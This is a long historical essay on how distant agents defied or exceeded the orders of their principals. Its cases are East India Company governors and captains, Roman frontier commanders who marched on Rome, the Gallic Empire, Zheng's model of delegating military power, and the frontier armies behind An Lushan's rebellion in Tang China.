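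Hastings regained control in September 1776, when one of his opponents, Colonel Monson, died and left him with the casting vote. In 1775, outvoted and angry, Hastings had authorised an agent in London to offer his resignation, but he soon changed his mind. The agent offered it anyway in October 1776, and the Directors accepted, not knowing that Monson had died the month before. When the news reached Calcutta in June 1777, Hastings had been back in control for about nine months. He said that his agent had exceeded his instructions, but General Clavering, the senior councillor, claimed the governor-generalship and demanded the keys of the fort. For several days both men issued orders as head of the government, until the judges of the Supreme Court in Calcutta ruled for Hastings. Parliament had set up that court beside the council without defining the limits of either's authority, as Marshman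 complains in *Hastings's Administration*, so it was fortunate that both men accepted the ruling.

Messages also crossed one another inside India. In March 1775 the Company's government at Bombay signed a treaty with a claimant to the leadership of the Marathas, the confederacy of chiefs who held much of western and central India. Bombay promised him troops in return for territory, including the island of Salsette, without first asking Calcutta. Hastings's council condemned the treaty and replaced it with another a year later. Then a letter arrived from the Directors approving the treaty that Calcutta had just replaced. The war resumed and ended in 1782, with the Company keeping Salsette but little else.

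Hastings is a poor example of a conqueror. Keith (1922), in *Speeches and Documents on Indian Policy*, calls him averse to conquest and credits him with restoring the Company's finances. His critics in London objected more to how he raised money. In 1781 and 1782 he pressed the Raja of Benares and the mother and grandmother of the Nawab of Oudh for large sums. Keith, who admires him, concedes that he sometimes used unworthy methods.

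The House of Commons asked for Hastings's recall in May 1782. The Directors agreed, but the Proprietors overruled them and he stayed. The 1784 Act ended the Proprietors' power to block a decision that the Directors and the Board had both approved. Hastings left voluntarily in 1785. The Commons then impeached him, with Edmund Burke leading the prosecution. His trial before the House of Lords ran from 13 February 1788 to 23 April 1795, when the Lords acquitted him.

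A Spanish official's *residencia* took place among the people he had governed, whereas Hastings's judges sat half a year's voyage from most of the witnesses and took seven years to reach a verdict. The trial seems unlikely to have frightened his successors into obedience, though it must have made them somewhat more careful about money.

Parliament responded to the deadlock in the council with an amending act in 1786 that let the governor-general override his councillors, a power Hastings had requested without success. The act left fewer people in Calcutta able to stop an ambitious governor-general.

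### Wellesley's wars

Lord Wellesley, who reached India in 1798, wanted to make the Company the arbiter of every dispute between Indian states. He usually pursued this through subsidiary alliances, in which an Indian ruler accepted a force of Company troops, paid for it in money or land, and gave up control of his foreign relations. Rulers who resisted, or whom Wellesley suspected of dealing with France, lost more. Tipu Sultan of Mysore died defending his capital in 1799. In 1801 the Company took over the Carnatic, in the south-east, and forced the Nawab of Oudh to surrender much of his territory.

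The ministers in London accepted most of this. Philips finds that Henry Dundas, who ran the Board until 1801, broadly supported Wellesley's foreign policy. Lord Castlereagh, who took over in 1802, confirmed the annexation of the Carnatic and the treaty with Oudh, and the Company kept the land, though he hinted that it now had enough. Jacob Bosanquet, the chairman of the Directors, signed the dispatch confirming the Oudh treaty only because the law obliged him to, and said the measures seemed to him fundamentally unjust.

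Wellesley's boldest treaty was with Baji Rao, the Peshwa and nominal head of the Marathas. A rival chief had driven him from his capital, Poona, and he fled to Bassein, near Bombay, to ask for help. On the last day of 1802 he accepted a Company force at Poona and British mediation in his quarrels with other Indian princes. The other Maratha chiefs were likely to resist these terms.

| Date | In India | In London |
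|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1802 | The Peshwa signs the Treaty of Bassein | |
| 14 May 1803 | | Castlereagh, with the news just in, writes privately to approve |
| August 1803 | War begins with two Maratha chiefs, Sindhia and the Raja of Nagpur | |
| 16 December 1803 | | Castlereagh asks Bosanquet for a frank discussion of the treaty |
| 17 and 30 December 1803 | The Raja of Nagpur and then Sindhia make peace | |
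| March 1804 | | Castlereagh sends a dispatch criticising the treaty |

In the dispatch of March 1804, Castlereagh argued that an alliance with one Maratha chief would bring war with the others, and he wanted the Company's force moved out of Poona. He was right about the war, but Wellesley had already fought and won it by the time the dispatch reached Calcutta, so the advice no longer applied. In the spring of 1804, ministers got Parliament to thank Wellesley and the army for their victories, while carefully avoiding the question of whether the war had been justified.

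Ministers could not have stopped the war by letter. One of Castlereagh's orders, from November 1802, had taken nearly six months to arrive. At that speed, even an immediate veto of Wellesley's treaty, sent in mid-May 1803, would have reached him in early November, after Sindhia had lost the main battles. Castlereagh instead approved the treaty that May, and later admitted that he had written without the papers he needed to form a judgement and without reading the ones he had. He attacked the treaty the following March and thanked Wellesley in Parliament a few weeks later, so it is difficult to say what obeying him would have meant.

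Wellesley also used delay in ways that suited his superiors, as when he failed to carry out an order that he correctly expected them to regret. Under Britain's 1802 peace with France, the Company had to hand back the French settlements in India. In October ministers thought that war might return and ordered him to keep the settlements. In November they changed their minds and told him to stop evading the treaty. The second order reached him on 8 May 1803, ten days before Britain and France were at war again. He had guessed that war was coming and had told the governor of Madras to surrender nothing without specific instructions from Bengal. When a French captain-general arrived at Pondicherry in July to take possession, the British were still there.

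The Directors were less forgiving than the ministers, and they objected to more than Wellesley's conquests. They had been quarrelling with him since 1798 over his use of ships built in India, which undercut the London shipowners, who had a strong party among the Directors. He also told Castlereagh there was little prospect of reducing the Indian government's spending or debt. Then the war with Holkar, the Maratha chief who had driven out the Peshwa, went badly. According to Keith, the Directors had already secured Wellesley's recall when he failed to take the fortress of Bharatpur in 1805.

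Lord Cornwallis, an earlier governor-general, replaced Wellesley and came out to stop the expansion, but died within months. His successor, Sir George Barlow, gave a few places back to Sindhia and left the princes of Rajputana exposed to the Marathas. The Company kept nearly everything else, so the recall ended Wellesley's career in India without undoing his work. By 1819 another governor-general had ended the Marathas' political power.

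### Sind, 1843

Ellenborough, whom the chairmen had told in 1829 that their orders usually came too late, arrived in India as governor-general in 1842. A British army had just perished in the retreat from Kabul, and he was anxious to restore the Company's reputation. Sind, on the lower Indus, belonged to a group of rulers called amirs, who already had treaties binding them to the Company. Ellenborough sent General Sir Charles Napier there with wide powers to judge whether the amirs had been loyal and to impose a harsher treaty.

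Napier wrote in his journal that the British had no right to seize Sind, but that they would do it, and "a very advantageous, useful, humane piece of rascality it will be." He defeated the amirs at Miani on 17 February 1843 and won a second battle near Hyderabad on 24 March. Ellenborough, the governor-general, annexed the country. He had backed Napier throughout, so if anyone exceeded his authority, it was mainly Ellenborough. *Inadvertent Expansion* treats the conquest as a leading case of officials taking territory without authority from the capital.

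This time the message lag was much shorter, because steamers and the land crossing through Egypt had cut the journey between Bombay and London to about six or seven weeks. Ministers knew about Miani that spring and could have had an answer in India by early summer. That was too late to prevent the second battle, which came only five weeks after the first, but still early enough to give Sind back.

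Sir Robert Peel's cabinet disliked the conquest of Sind but kept the territory. William Gladstone, who had just joined the cabinet, recalled many years later that it had disapproved, he believed unanimously, but had thought that abandoning Sind would do more harm than keeping it. The Directors condemned the treatment of the amirs as unjust. In April 1844 they recalled Ellenborough against the cabinet's wishes. Parliament had meanwhile thanked Napier, who stayed on as governor of Sind until 1847 and received a fortune in prize money. Keith, who was not hostile to British rule, wrote that Britain annexed Sind "without adequate justification".

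The communication lag in 1843 was perhaps a quarter of what it had been under Wellesley, so an order could now arrive soon enough to reverse a conquest. The result was still much the same, because no one in the cabinet wanted to give that order.

### Trading on their own account

The Company's servants took bribes and traded on the side far more often than they seized provinces, and the motives for the two were different. The Company paid them badly and expected them to make up the difference through private trade, which they could usually do without fighting anyone.

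In the early 1760s, Company servants in Bengal claimed that their private trade inside the province should be exempt from duties that Indian merchants had to pay. Mir Kasim, the nawab whom the Company had put in power in 1760, responded by abolishing the duties for everybody. The Company's council in Calcutta demanded that he restore them for Indians only, over the objections of its president and the young Warren Hastings. The dispute led to a war in which Mir Kasim massacred his European prisoners and the Company's troops defeated him and his allies at Buxar in October 1764. Nobody in London had ordered any of this, and the councillors had acted to protect their own incomes. The war left the Company in control of Bengal.

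Parliament's first attempt at reform, in 1773, did little about this. According to Banglapedia's *Pitt's India Act, 1784*, corruption in Bengal remained as rampant as before.

The sociologists Erikson and Bearman studied private trade at sea. They used a catalogue of the Company's logs and journals to reconstruct 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833, with more than 26,000 trips from one port to the next. By 1680 the Company had stopped trading between Asian ports and wanted its ships to load and come straight home, but it let the officers use part of the hold for their own goods. A captain could therefore make money by missing the season for the voyage home and spending an extra year carrying goods around Asia in the Company's ship, at the Company's expense.

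Captains did not record their private trading, so Erikson and Bearman inferred it. They counted a voyage as private trading if the ship stayed in Asia longer than average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. They excluded simple shuttles between two ports because the Company sometimes hired its ships out for those. Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, 288 met the test, or about 27 per cent. As a check, they reasoned that private traders would need to know the local markets. Among captains who had already visited four or more of the regions on their route, 66 per cent of voyages were private by this measure, compared with 18 per cent among captains who knew only one.

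They then drew the Company's whole trading network for each four-year period and deleted the private voyages. In the periods beginning in 1712, 1720 and 1728, the network broke into two unconnected parts. In the 1712 period, the break fell between India and Indonesia. The network held together better when they instead deleted the same number of other voyages to the same destinations. They repeated this with 100 random deletions for each period and got the same result. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports that later became part of the network.

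Erikson and Bearman picked out voyages because they were long and doubled back, and a ship that wanders between ports for a year will connect more of them than a ship that goes to Canton and comes home. Matching by destination does not remove that advantage, so part of the measured effect comes from how the voyages were defined. The deletions establish that the wandering voyages held the network together, but the claim that captains wandered for private profit rests on other evidence. That evidence, which includes their cargo allowances, the pattern of experience and the Directors' constant complaints, seems strong enough.

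Erikson and Bearman conclude that the captains' disobedience, which cost the Company money every year, also gave it a network that no rival could match. The Directors did not plan this. They urged captains to make "speedy passage", paid bonuses for punctuality and owed the shipowners fees whenever a ship was late. Erikson and Bearman cite an estimate that these fees could take up to 36 per cent of a season's profits.

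The English company's main rival was the Dutch East India Company. In *Trading States, Trading Places*, the sociologist Julia Adams describes the Netherlands, with about 1.5 million people, as the first truly global commercial power. In a later article, from 1996, she studied how the Dutch company lost control of its agents. As Erikson and Bearman summarise her work, the company refused to let its men share in the trade between Asian ports and tried to control them through a single headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. Officials there learned to profit from the existing routes and neglected new ones, above all direct trade with China.

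In Adams's account, the Dutch company's control over its agents finally broke down when they no longer needed it to send their money home. An official with an illicit fortune in Batavia had to get it to Amsterdam, and for a long time the company controlled most of the ways of doing so. The growth of the English company gave him other ways, and the old controls stopped working, even though letters between Batavia and Amsterdam had not become any slower.

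Some evidence suggests, however, that a company could keep some control over people it could not see. Wezel and Ruef (2017), in *Agents with Principles*, examined the personnel records of more than half a million seafarers in Dutch service. Monitoring reduced desertion while the Dutch company treated private trade as subordinate to its chain of command. When it put private trade first, ties between the men worked better. Both findings concern desertion by sailors, so they are only limited evidence about governors.

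### Who gained and who paid

Whether all this hurt the principal depends on which principal one means. A useful comparison is the Royal African Company, which held the English monopoly on trade with West Africa, including the slave trade, from 1672. Norton (2015), in *Principal Agent Relations and the Decline of the Royal African Company*, describes it as both an agent of the crown and the principal of its own traders on the coast. The company raised £111,100 from investors, and by 1692 it owed about £150,000. It kept up forts, held off other European powers and sold captives to West Indian planters on long credit, all of which benefited the empire at the shareholders' expense.

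The East India Company was in the same double position, but its shareholders did much better. The law set their dividend at 8 per cent in 1784 and 10½ per cent in 1793. A governor-general's war could run up debts and alarm the Directors, but it did not normally reduce the dividend. From 1834 the dividend was a charge on the revenues of India, so it was even more secure by the time of the conquest of Sind. The shareholders had more reason to resent the captains than the governors-general, because the captains' delays directly reduced trading profits. In the long run, though, they shared in the trade that those captains opened up.

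The British state gained the most from conquest and took the least risk. Ministers repeatedly condemned conquest in Acts of Parliament while keeping what the governors conquered. From 1767 the government also required the Company to pay it £400,000 a year to keep its Indian territories. When ministers complained about Wellesley, they were mostly worried about debt, embarrassment in Parliament and the danger of a war that went wrong. These concerns were real, but they did not lead anyone to return the land he had taken from Oudh.

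Indians paid for most of it, largely through land taxes that supported the Company's armies and serviced its debts. Under a subsidiary alliance, an Indian ruler also paid for the troops who took away his independence. In Bengal the new rulers did little to protect cultivators from excessive taxation, and the Company's £400,000 payment to the British government increased the demand for revenue. By the usual estimate, the famine of 1770 killed about a third of the province's people, and the Directors afterwards had to ask for relief from the payment. In 1783 a House of Commons committee wrote in *Observations on the State of the Company's Affairs in India* that Company rule had brought Indians of every rank to "depression and misery". In 1812 another Commons committee, which was preparing the renewal of the Company's powers, found that the Company's rule had on the whole benefited Indians,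 who had no vote on either report.

The captains' trade also had victims, contrary to Erikson and Bearman's claim that it created "a connected market with benefits for all participants". Their best-documented private trader, Henry Kent of the *Dragon*, spent several months of 1753 at Madagascar exchanging guns and brandy for people. He put 74 captives in his hold and took on 71 more from another Company ship. He put down a revolt among the captives before sailing for Madras, and what became of them is not recorded in any log.

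The governors enlarged the empire without the Company's permission, but none of them tried to keep India for himself. Hastings went home and stood trial. Wellesley handed over to Cornwallis, and Ellenborough gave up command of an army of more than 200,000 men because the Company's directors in London had voted to recall him.

The Company's servants did sometimes turn on a governor, as at Madras in August 1776. The governor, Lord Pigot, wanted to restore a deposed raja, which threatened the claims of Company men who had lent money against the raja's revenues. A majority of his council had him arrested. Like the judges at Lima who arrested their viceroy in 1544, they claimed to be upholding lawful government. The Directors ordered that Pigot be restored to office and then brought home, but he died in custody in May 1777, before the order reached Madras.

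## Roman provincial commanders who marched on Rome

Rome's frontier commanders were usually only weeks away from their emperor, much closer than the Company's governors were to London, yet in AD 69 and again in 193 several of them led or sent armies into Italy to take his place. They could do this because the governor of a frontier province also commanded its legions, each with about 5,000 professional soldiers.

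### How far the legions were from Rome

Scheidel estimates the distances with ORBIS, a computer model of Roman roads, rivers and sea routes around the year 200. An army in the model marches 30 kilometres a day, though he thinks 20 may be more realistic over several weeks. Couriers average 67 kilometres a day by road. The courier times below are calculated at that speed along the armies' routes, so they are rough and don't account for shortcuts by sea.

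| Legions in | March to Rome | Courier to Rome, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Upper Danube | 36–39 days | 16–17 days |
| Rhine | 40–56 days | 18–25 days |
| Lower Danube and Dacia | 43–64 days | 19–29 days |
| Spain (in the year 14) | 64–68 days | 29–30 days |
| Britain | 72–75 days | 32–34 days |
| Syria and the rest of Roman Asia | 16–19 weeks | 50–60 days |

In summer a ship could beat most of these times. When Nero died in June 68, a freedman named Icelus reached Galba, the governor of Nearer Spain, on the seventh day, according to the passage of Plutarch that Ramsay cites. News travelled more slowly in winter. Pertinax became emperor on 1 January 193, but officials in Alexandria did not announce it until 6 March, three weeks before his death.

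Roman commanders rebelled more often than Spanish viceroys, even though a viceroy writing home from Mexico City in 1770 waited about six times as long for a reply as a Roman commander in Cologne would have. Longer delays therefore don't explain why the Romans rebelled more.

Comparing the Roman armies with one another gives the claim no more support. Tacitus wrote in *The Histories* (trans. A. S. Kline, 2016) that no legions behaved better in the civil wars of 68–69 than those in distant Britain. He credited either the sea between them and the trouble or hard campaigns that had taught them to hate the enemy more. The legions of the upper Danube were the nearest to Rome, and Scheidel points out that officers from the northern Balkans later supplied most of the emperors for almost four centuries.

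### The wars of 68–69

| Claimant | Troops at the start | Hailed as emperor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galba | Nearer Spain, 1 legion | April 68 | Murdered in Rome, January 69 |
| Vitellius | Lower Germany, 4 legions | January 69 | Killed in Rome, December 69 |
| Otho | The guard in Rome | January 69 | Killed himself after a defeat, April 69 |
| Vespasian | Judaea, 3 legions | July 69 | Ruled until 79 |
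| Didius Julianus | The guard in Rome | March 193 | Killed in Rome, June 193 |
| Septimius Severus | Upper Pannonia, on the Danube, 3 legions | April 193 | Ruled until 211 |
| Pescennius Niger | Syria, 3 legions | April 193 | Defeated and killed, 194 |
| Clodius Albinus | Britain, 3 legions | 195 or 196 | Defeated near Lyon, 197 |

In March 68 Vindex, who governed part of Gaul and had no legion, rose against Nero and asked Galba to join him. According to the biographer Suetonius, Galba had intercepted Nero's secret orders for his death, which gave him a strong reason to consider the request. Galba's soldiers hailed him as emperor in April, though he cautiously called himself only the representative of the Senate and people.

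Verginius Rufus, the governor of Upper Germany, destroyed Vindex's force at Vesontio, now Besançon. Some ancient writers claimed that the two commanders had secretly made a deal and that the battle was an accident. The historian Barbara Levick notes that Verginius looked loyal until 8 June, when news that "other armies" had defected reached Nero. Verginius's soldiers offered him the throne, and he refused it. Nero killed himself on 9 June, after his guards deserted him and before any provincial army came near Rome. In Tacitus's account, Galba later told his heir that Nero fell because of his own savagery, not because of Vindex's harmless province or Galba's single legion. But soldiers had now learned that they could make an emperor outside Rome.

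Galba soon had trouble with distant subordinates of his own. Two legionary commanders in Lower Germany killed their governor, Fonteius Capito, on a charge of plotting revolt, before any order had arrived. Some believed they had urged him to rebel and invented the charge when he refused. Galba approved the killing because he could not undo it, as Nicholas I later approved the annexation of the Amur.

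On 1 January 69, two legions at Mainz refused to renew their oath to Galba. They pulled down his statues and swore loyalty to the Senate and people. Tacitus writes that a standard-bearer brought the news that night to Cologne, where Vitellius, the new governor of Lower Germany, was at dinner. In Plutarch's life of Galba, an officer told the mutineers that they seemed to object to having any ruler at all, and reminded them that Vitellius was a day's march away. By 3 January, the legions of both German provinces had hailed Vitellius as emperor.

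A financial official in Belgic Gaul reported the mutiny to Galba, who responded on 10 January by adopting an heir named Piso. Going by the road distances in Ramsay's notes, the news had travelled nearly 1,300 Roman miles in at most nine days, almost three times the couriers' normal pace, but it was still a week out of date. The report described soldiers who were leaving the choice of emperor to the Senate, and a popular heir might have satisfied them, but they had chosen an emperor themselves by the time Galba acted.

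The adoption also infuriated Otho, a former governor of Lusitania who had hoped to be the heir. He won over the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's own troops in the capital, so his usurpation involved no message lag. Tacitus describes how the guards killed Galba and Piso in the middle of the city on 15 January.

Vitellius's generals were already on the march when they learned that Galba was dead. They had rebelled against Galba, but they kept going and defeated Otho in northern Italy in April. In July the eastern legions hailed Vespasian, who moved to Egypt, where he could cut off much of Rome's grain. The Danube legions joined him, and he told them to wait at Aquileia, at the head of the Adriatic. Antonius Primus, who commanded only one of those legions, led them into Italy anyway, and Vespasian was too far away to stop him. Primus beat Vitellius's army near Cremona in October, a victory that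 helped Vespasian win the throne.

### The race of 193

The Praetorian Guard murdered Pertinax on 28 March 193 and sold the throne to Didius Julianus, a rich senator. The news took at most twelve days to reach Carnuntum, near modern Vienna, where the troops of Septimius Severus hailed him as emperor on 9 April. Severus announced that he was coming to avenge Pertinax and entered Rome about two months later. By then the Senate had abandoned Julianus, and a soldier had killed him.

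Pescennius Niger's soldiers hailed him as emperor in Syria at about the same time, but his legions were at least sixteen weeks' march from Rome. Severus had the capital, the treasury and the Senate's recognition before Niger could have brought an army much more than halfway. Severus kept Clodius Albinus quiet in Britain by naming him Caesar, which made him junior ruler and apparent heir. He then defeated Niger in the east and turned on Albinus, who crossed to Gaul and lost his last battle in February 197. Severus could fight his rivals one at a time because they were far from Rome and from each other.

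### Why they wanted the throne

None of these commanders tried to keep his province as a separate state, probably mainly because of money. Most of the soldiers were on the frontiers, but the richest taxpayers lived around the Mediterranean. A governor who cut the Rhine off from Rome would also have cut his army off from much of its pay. His soldiers also wanted the bonus that new emperors customarily paid. Galba refused to pay it, saying that he chose his soldiers and did not buy them, which Tacitus thought noble for the state but dangerous for Galba.

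The governors had few local ties because they were senators posted for only a few years, and their property, families and prospects were mostly in Italy. Severus came from North Africa and had no particular interest in ruling the Danube. Once his soldiers had hailed him emperor, he also could not safely stop short of taking Rome, because whoever won there would want him dead.

People with local roots did attempt secession. In 69–70 Batavian troops from the Rhine delta rebelled, and some Gallic nobles joined them and proclaimed an empire of the Gauls. Most Gallic communities refused to take part, and Vespasian's generals ended the revolt within the year.

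### The Gallic Empire, 260–274

Nearly two centuries later, Postumus, a Roman general on the Rhine, did break away. In 260 the Persians captured the emperor Valerian, and his son Gallienus was busy defending Italy and the Danube. Postumus had let his men keep booty they had recovered from German raiders. When officials at Cologne demanded it in the name of Gallienus's young son, the soldiers besieged the city, killed the boy and made Postumus emperor.

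Postumus ruled Gaul, the Rhineland, Britain and for a time Spain. He appointed his own consuls and issued his own coins, but he did not march on Rome, even when Gallienus's cavalry commander at Milan declared for him in 268. His own men killed him the following year after he refused to let them sack Mainz. The emperor Aurelian recovered the territory in 274 and gave its last ruler, Tetricus, a governorship in southern Italy. Although the territory had in practice seceded, Postumus and his successors called themselves Roman emperors throughout.

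Scheidel finds that the borders broadly match marching times. The core of the Gallic Empire was closer to Cologne than to Milan, while Spain was much closer to Milan, which fits the Rhine army's failure to hold Spain. By contrast, the borders of the four great prefectures of the fourth century were unrelated to travel time from their centres, and none of the prefectures became a separate state.

This is good evidence that distance affected where an empire split. Distance explains less about why Postumus stayed in Gaul, whereas Vitellius had sent his army to Italy, since a letter from Cologne took about as long in 260 as in 69. By 260 Germans were raiding Gaul in force, and the central emperor could not defend it. The soldiers and the local population wanted an emperor on the Rhine, and marching to Italy would have left their homes exposed. Postumus could also pay his army from the combined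 taxes of Gaul, Britain and Spain, which no single frontier province could have matched.

### Pliny and Corbulo

Around 110 the emperor Trajan sent Pliny the Younger to govern Bithynia and Pontus, on the southern coast of the Black Sea. By Ramsay's distances, a letter from there took at least 24 days by the normal post, so an exchange took about seven weeks or more. Pliny wrote about sixty letters anyway. He asked whether Prusa could build new baths, and whether Nicomedia, which had just had a serious fire, could form a company of 150 firemen. Trajan allowed the baths but refused the firemen, because he thought such associations turned political. Sometimes he told Pliny to decide for himself, since Pliny was there.

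Most of this business could wait, but in urgent cases Pliny acted without waiting for Trajan's answer. When his wife's grandfather died, he gave her a permit to use the imperial post before he had the emperor's approval. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *Ancient Life Letter Perfect* quotes his apology, in which he explained that "if I had waited it would have been too late." Before he asked Trajan how to deal with Christians, he had also begun executing those who would not give up their faith.

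Pliny had no legions, so his obedience is weak evidence of how a governor with an army would behave. Corbulo had four legions when he governed Lower Germany. In 47 he drove off raiders from across the Rhine and followed them into their country. He was already building a camp there when Claudius ordered him to bring his troops back over the river. Corbulo remarked that Roman generals had once been lucky men, but he obeyed, and he had his soldiers dig a canal to keep them busy. The order arrived in time because he was conquering territory step by step, which took longer than an exchange of letters.

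Corbulo later spent more than ten years commanding in the east, at the far end of the courier network, and never rebelled. In 67 Nero summoned him to Greece and ordered him to kill himself, which he did. Nero did much the same to the commanders of the two German armies. Governors now had reason to fear that loyalty would not save them, and Galba joined Vindex a few months later.

### How emperors protected themselves

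An emperor could recall a governor at any time, and most governors of military provinces served about three years, which left them little time to build a following among the soldiers. Separate officials called procurators handled the money and wrote to the emperor directly. A procurator reported the Rhine mutiny to Galba, and one of Vitellius's first acts was to kill that procurator. Another carried out Galba's order to execute the rebellious governor of Africa. Commodus is said to have kept governors' children in Rome as hostages, and Severus used these hostages against Niger's commanders in 193.

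Emperors also tried to keep any one governor from controlling too many soldiers. Tacitus thought wide distances between armies best maintained discipline, because the soldiers could not easily combine. In 89 the governor of Upper Germany rebelled with two legions that shared a camp at Mainz, and Domitian then banned keeping two legions in one camp. Severus divided Syria, and he or his son Caracalla divided Britain. After Caracalla moved a boundary on the Danube, no governor had more than two legions.

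When invasions grew larger, a governor with two legions could not stop a major attack, so an emperor had to lead the defence himself or give one general the troops of several provinces. In 249 the emperor Philip put a senator named Decius in charge of the disordered Danube armies. The soldiers hailed Decius as emperor, and he returned to Italy and killed Philip in battle.

Diocletian, who became emperor in 284, roughly doubled the number of provinces. He and Constantine also separated civil from military command. A frontier general led the soldiers, but civil officials controlled their food and pay, so neither could easily revolt without the other. The general and the officials also had to cooperate before an army could move. In 354, troops at Chalon nearly rioted because their supplies had not arrived, and the emperor sent his chief civil official to face them. The historian Zosimus accused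 Constantine of weakening the frontier by moving its best troops to cities far behind it. Zosimus hated Constantine, and it is hard to separate the harm done by the reforms from the harm done by stronger enemies.

Emperors could shorten the message lag by moving closer to the armies. From the late third century they governed from cities such as Trier, Milan and Sirmium, and often shared the empire with co-emperors. Edward Gibbon writes in a footnote (CCEL, *Note 089*) that a magistrate named Caesarius left Antioch one night in the late fourth century and reached the emperor's capital at Constantinople, 725 Roman miles away, on the sixth day. But stationing an emperor in each region also gave that region its own court and army. Scheidel calculates that the border that permanently divided the empire in 395 was equally far, in travel time, from Milan and Constantinople.

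### When an empire can afford strong generals

China's emperors also needed large frontier armies, but they usually kept their generals weaker. In *Military Moral Hazard and the Fate of Empires*, the economist Charles Zheng (2015) calculates that the army put 61.7 per cent of Roman emperors on the throne, compared with 20 per cent of Chinese emperors.

His model reduces an empire to a soldier and a farmer. A planner chooses how much power to delegate to the soldier, from 0 to 1. More power improves the soldier's chances of both winning a foreign war and overthrowing the government. If a revolt would succeed three times in ten, the soldier stays loyal only if he receives at least three tenths of the empire's wealth. The farmer gets the rest, and if that is too little he stops working. The planner looks for the level of delegation that produces the most total wealth.

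Under Zheng's assumptions, the answer depends on a single number:

θ = [π / (1 − π)] × (1 + b/a)

Here π is the chance of a foreign war in a given year, a is the empire's own wealth, and b is what it can take from a defeated enemy. A strong army is useful only during foreign wars, but it threatens the government all the time. It therefore makes sense to delegate more power when wars are more frequent and enemies are richer.

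Zheng estimates π from lists of battles on Wikipedia and wealth from the populations of large cities. He gets a θ of 0.224 for Rome from 200 BCE to 476 CE, and 0.075 for China from 221 BCE to 280 CE. As an illustration, if the chances of winning a war and of succeeding in a revolt both equal the level of delegation, the best level is about 0.21 for Rome and 0.07 for China.

Plunder contributes very little to Zheng's result, although he emphasises that Rome had rich enemies to plunder. Setting it to zero lowers Rome's θ only from 0.224 to 0.214. Nearly all the difference between Rome and China comes from the number of recorded battles, 119 in 676 years for Rome against 35 in 501 years for China. The two lists come from different editors, who may not have agreed on what counts as a battle. A quarter of the Roman battles were against Carthaginians and Greeks, whom Rome had conquered before it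 had emperors. Zheng starts early to capture the conditions that shaped Roman institutions, but Rome chose to fight many of those wars. His main model treats wars as events that an empire does not choose, though he lets both sides choose war in an appendix.

The comparison also weakens over longer periods. For imperial China up to 1800, θ is 0.203, close to Rome's, and the same illustration gives a best level of 0.19. After 192, Rome's θ falls to 0.148, below the 0.194 Zheng finds for China after 1279. Later Rome should therefore have controlled its generals more tightly than China did, but it never did. Zheng admits the mismatch and attributes it to habits left over from the early empire.

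Zheng gives slow messages as a reason to delegate, but his model includes no message lag, so it cannot show how much lag mattered. It has only one soldier, so it cannot represent Severus's race against his rivals or Tacitus's advice to keep armies apart. A successful rebel always takes the whole empire, which excludes breakaway states like the one Postumus ruled in Gaul. The planner also seeks the best outcome for everyone, whereas Nero was mostly concerned with his own survival. The model is most useful for its central trade-off between delegating military power and risking revolt, which Philip faced when he sent Decius to the Danube.

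Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, offer a rival explanation based on where attacks came from. China faced one severe threat, from the steppe to its north, which favoured a single state with a single defence, while Europe faced smaller threats from several sides, which favoured separate defences. They estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade raised the long-run probability of a united China by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points. Their explanation fits the Gallic Empire better than Zheng's model does, since Postumus's supporters wanted a defence of their own while Gallienus was fighting elsewhere.

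Under the Sui and Tang dynasties, from the late sixth century, Chinese emperors came to give frontier commanders civil as well as military power, much as early Rome had done. Zheng finds that the army's share in making emperors rose to 32 per cent in that period. In 755 one of those commanders, An Lushan, marched on the capital.

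## An Lushan's rebellion in Tang China

An Lushan commanded three neighbouring frontier armies for the Tang dynasty, which had ruled China since 618. On 16 December 755 he marched out of Fanyang, near modern Beijing, and seven months later his troops held both imperial capitals. The war lasted until 763. Ko and colleagues count it among the deadliest wars of the pre-industrial world, though they warn that all such death tolls are highly speculative. The emperor knew of the revolt within days, so slow messages can only have been a small part of the cause.

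### How the frontier armies became permanent

In the seventh century, Tang generals seldom kept the same soldiers for long. The core of the army was a militia of about 600,000 men who farmed for most of the year, trained in winter and took turns guarding the capital, Chang'an (now Xi'an). Roughly two thirds of the regiments that historians can locate were in the capital's region and the one next to it. For a campaign, the court sent a general to lead an army of militiamen, conscripts and steppe allies. Afterwards the soldiers went home and the general returned to Chang'an.

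This arrangement broke down late in the century, when the Tibetans and a revived Turkish state proved too strong to defeat in one season. Expeditions could neither win nor safely leave, so they became garrisons. Filling these with conscripts on tours of two or three years was expensive, and it replaced soldiers with beginners just as they had learned to fight. In 737 the court told its commanders to recruit volunteers for long service, offering permanent tax exemption, and land and houses for families who came along. So many men enlisted that the court sent the remaining conscripts home the next year. By 742 about 477,000 soldiers were serving in ten frontier commands, nine of them under a military governor, or *jiedushi*. Distance helped make these armies permanent because marching men to the border and back took so long, not because couriers were slow.

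The governors gradually gained other powers. Frontier spending rose from about 2 million strings of coins a year before 713 to 14 or 15 million by 755. The court could not haul enough grain to the border to feed the armies, so they bought food nearby, used local taxes and ran their own farms, which in 749 grew enough to feed 265,000 soldiers for a year. A governor controlled this revenue as well as the troops, and he chose many of his own subordinates. A frontier soldier therefore owed his pay, land and promotion to the same man. Diocletian had divided these powers among separate officials in the Roman Empire more than four centuries earlier.

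For decades the governors obeyed anyway. As Pulleyblank (1951) explains in *The Background and Early Life of An Lu-shan*, most of them were aristocrats or scholars who wanted to become ministers and thought a frontier victory would help. The court also moved them often, before they could build a following. It sometimes attached "controllers" to an army to report on its general. At first these were censors, who investigated official misconduct, but from about 737 they were palace eunuchs.

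### What An had and the court lacked

An was a professional soldier of Sogdian and Turkic descent (the Sogdians were a Central Asian trading people) and could not read Chinese. He became governor of Pinglu, in the far north-east, in 742, of neighbouring Fanyang in 744, and of Hedong, to the west, in 751. Together his three commands had about 164,000 men, more than a third of the frontier army. Skaff points out in *Barbarians at the Gates* that Tang rules limited senior officers to four years in one place, but An had held two of his commands for over a decade. Skaff adds that the court had let its inspection system decay. Pulleyblank found no mention of a eunuch controller attached to An.

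The court had partly chosen this situation. From 747 the chief minister, Li Linfu, gave the great commands to non-Chinese generals. The traditional explanation is that he wanted to stop successful governors from coming home to compete for his job, and he saw no threat from generals who could not read. But earlier governors had stayed loyal because they hoped to run the government in Chang'an, and An Lushan could hardly hope for that.

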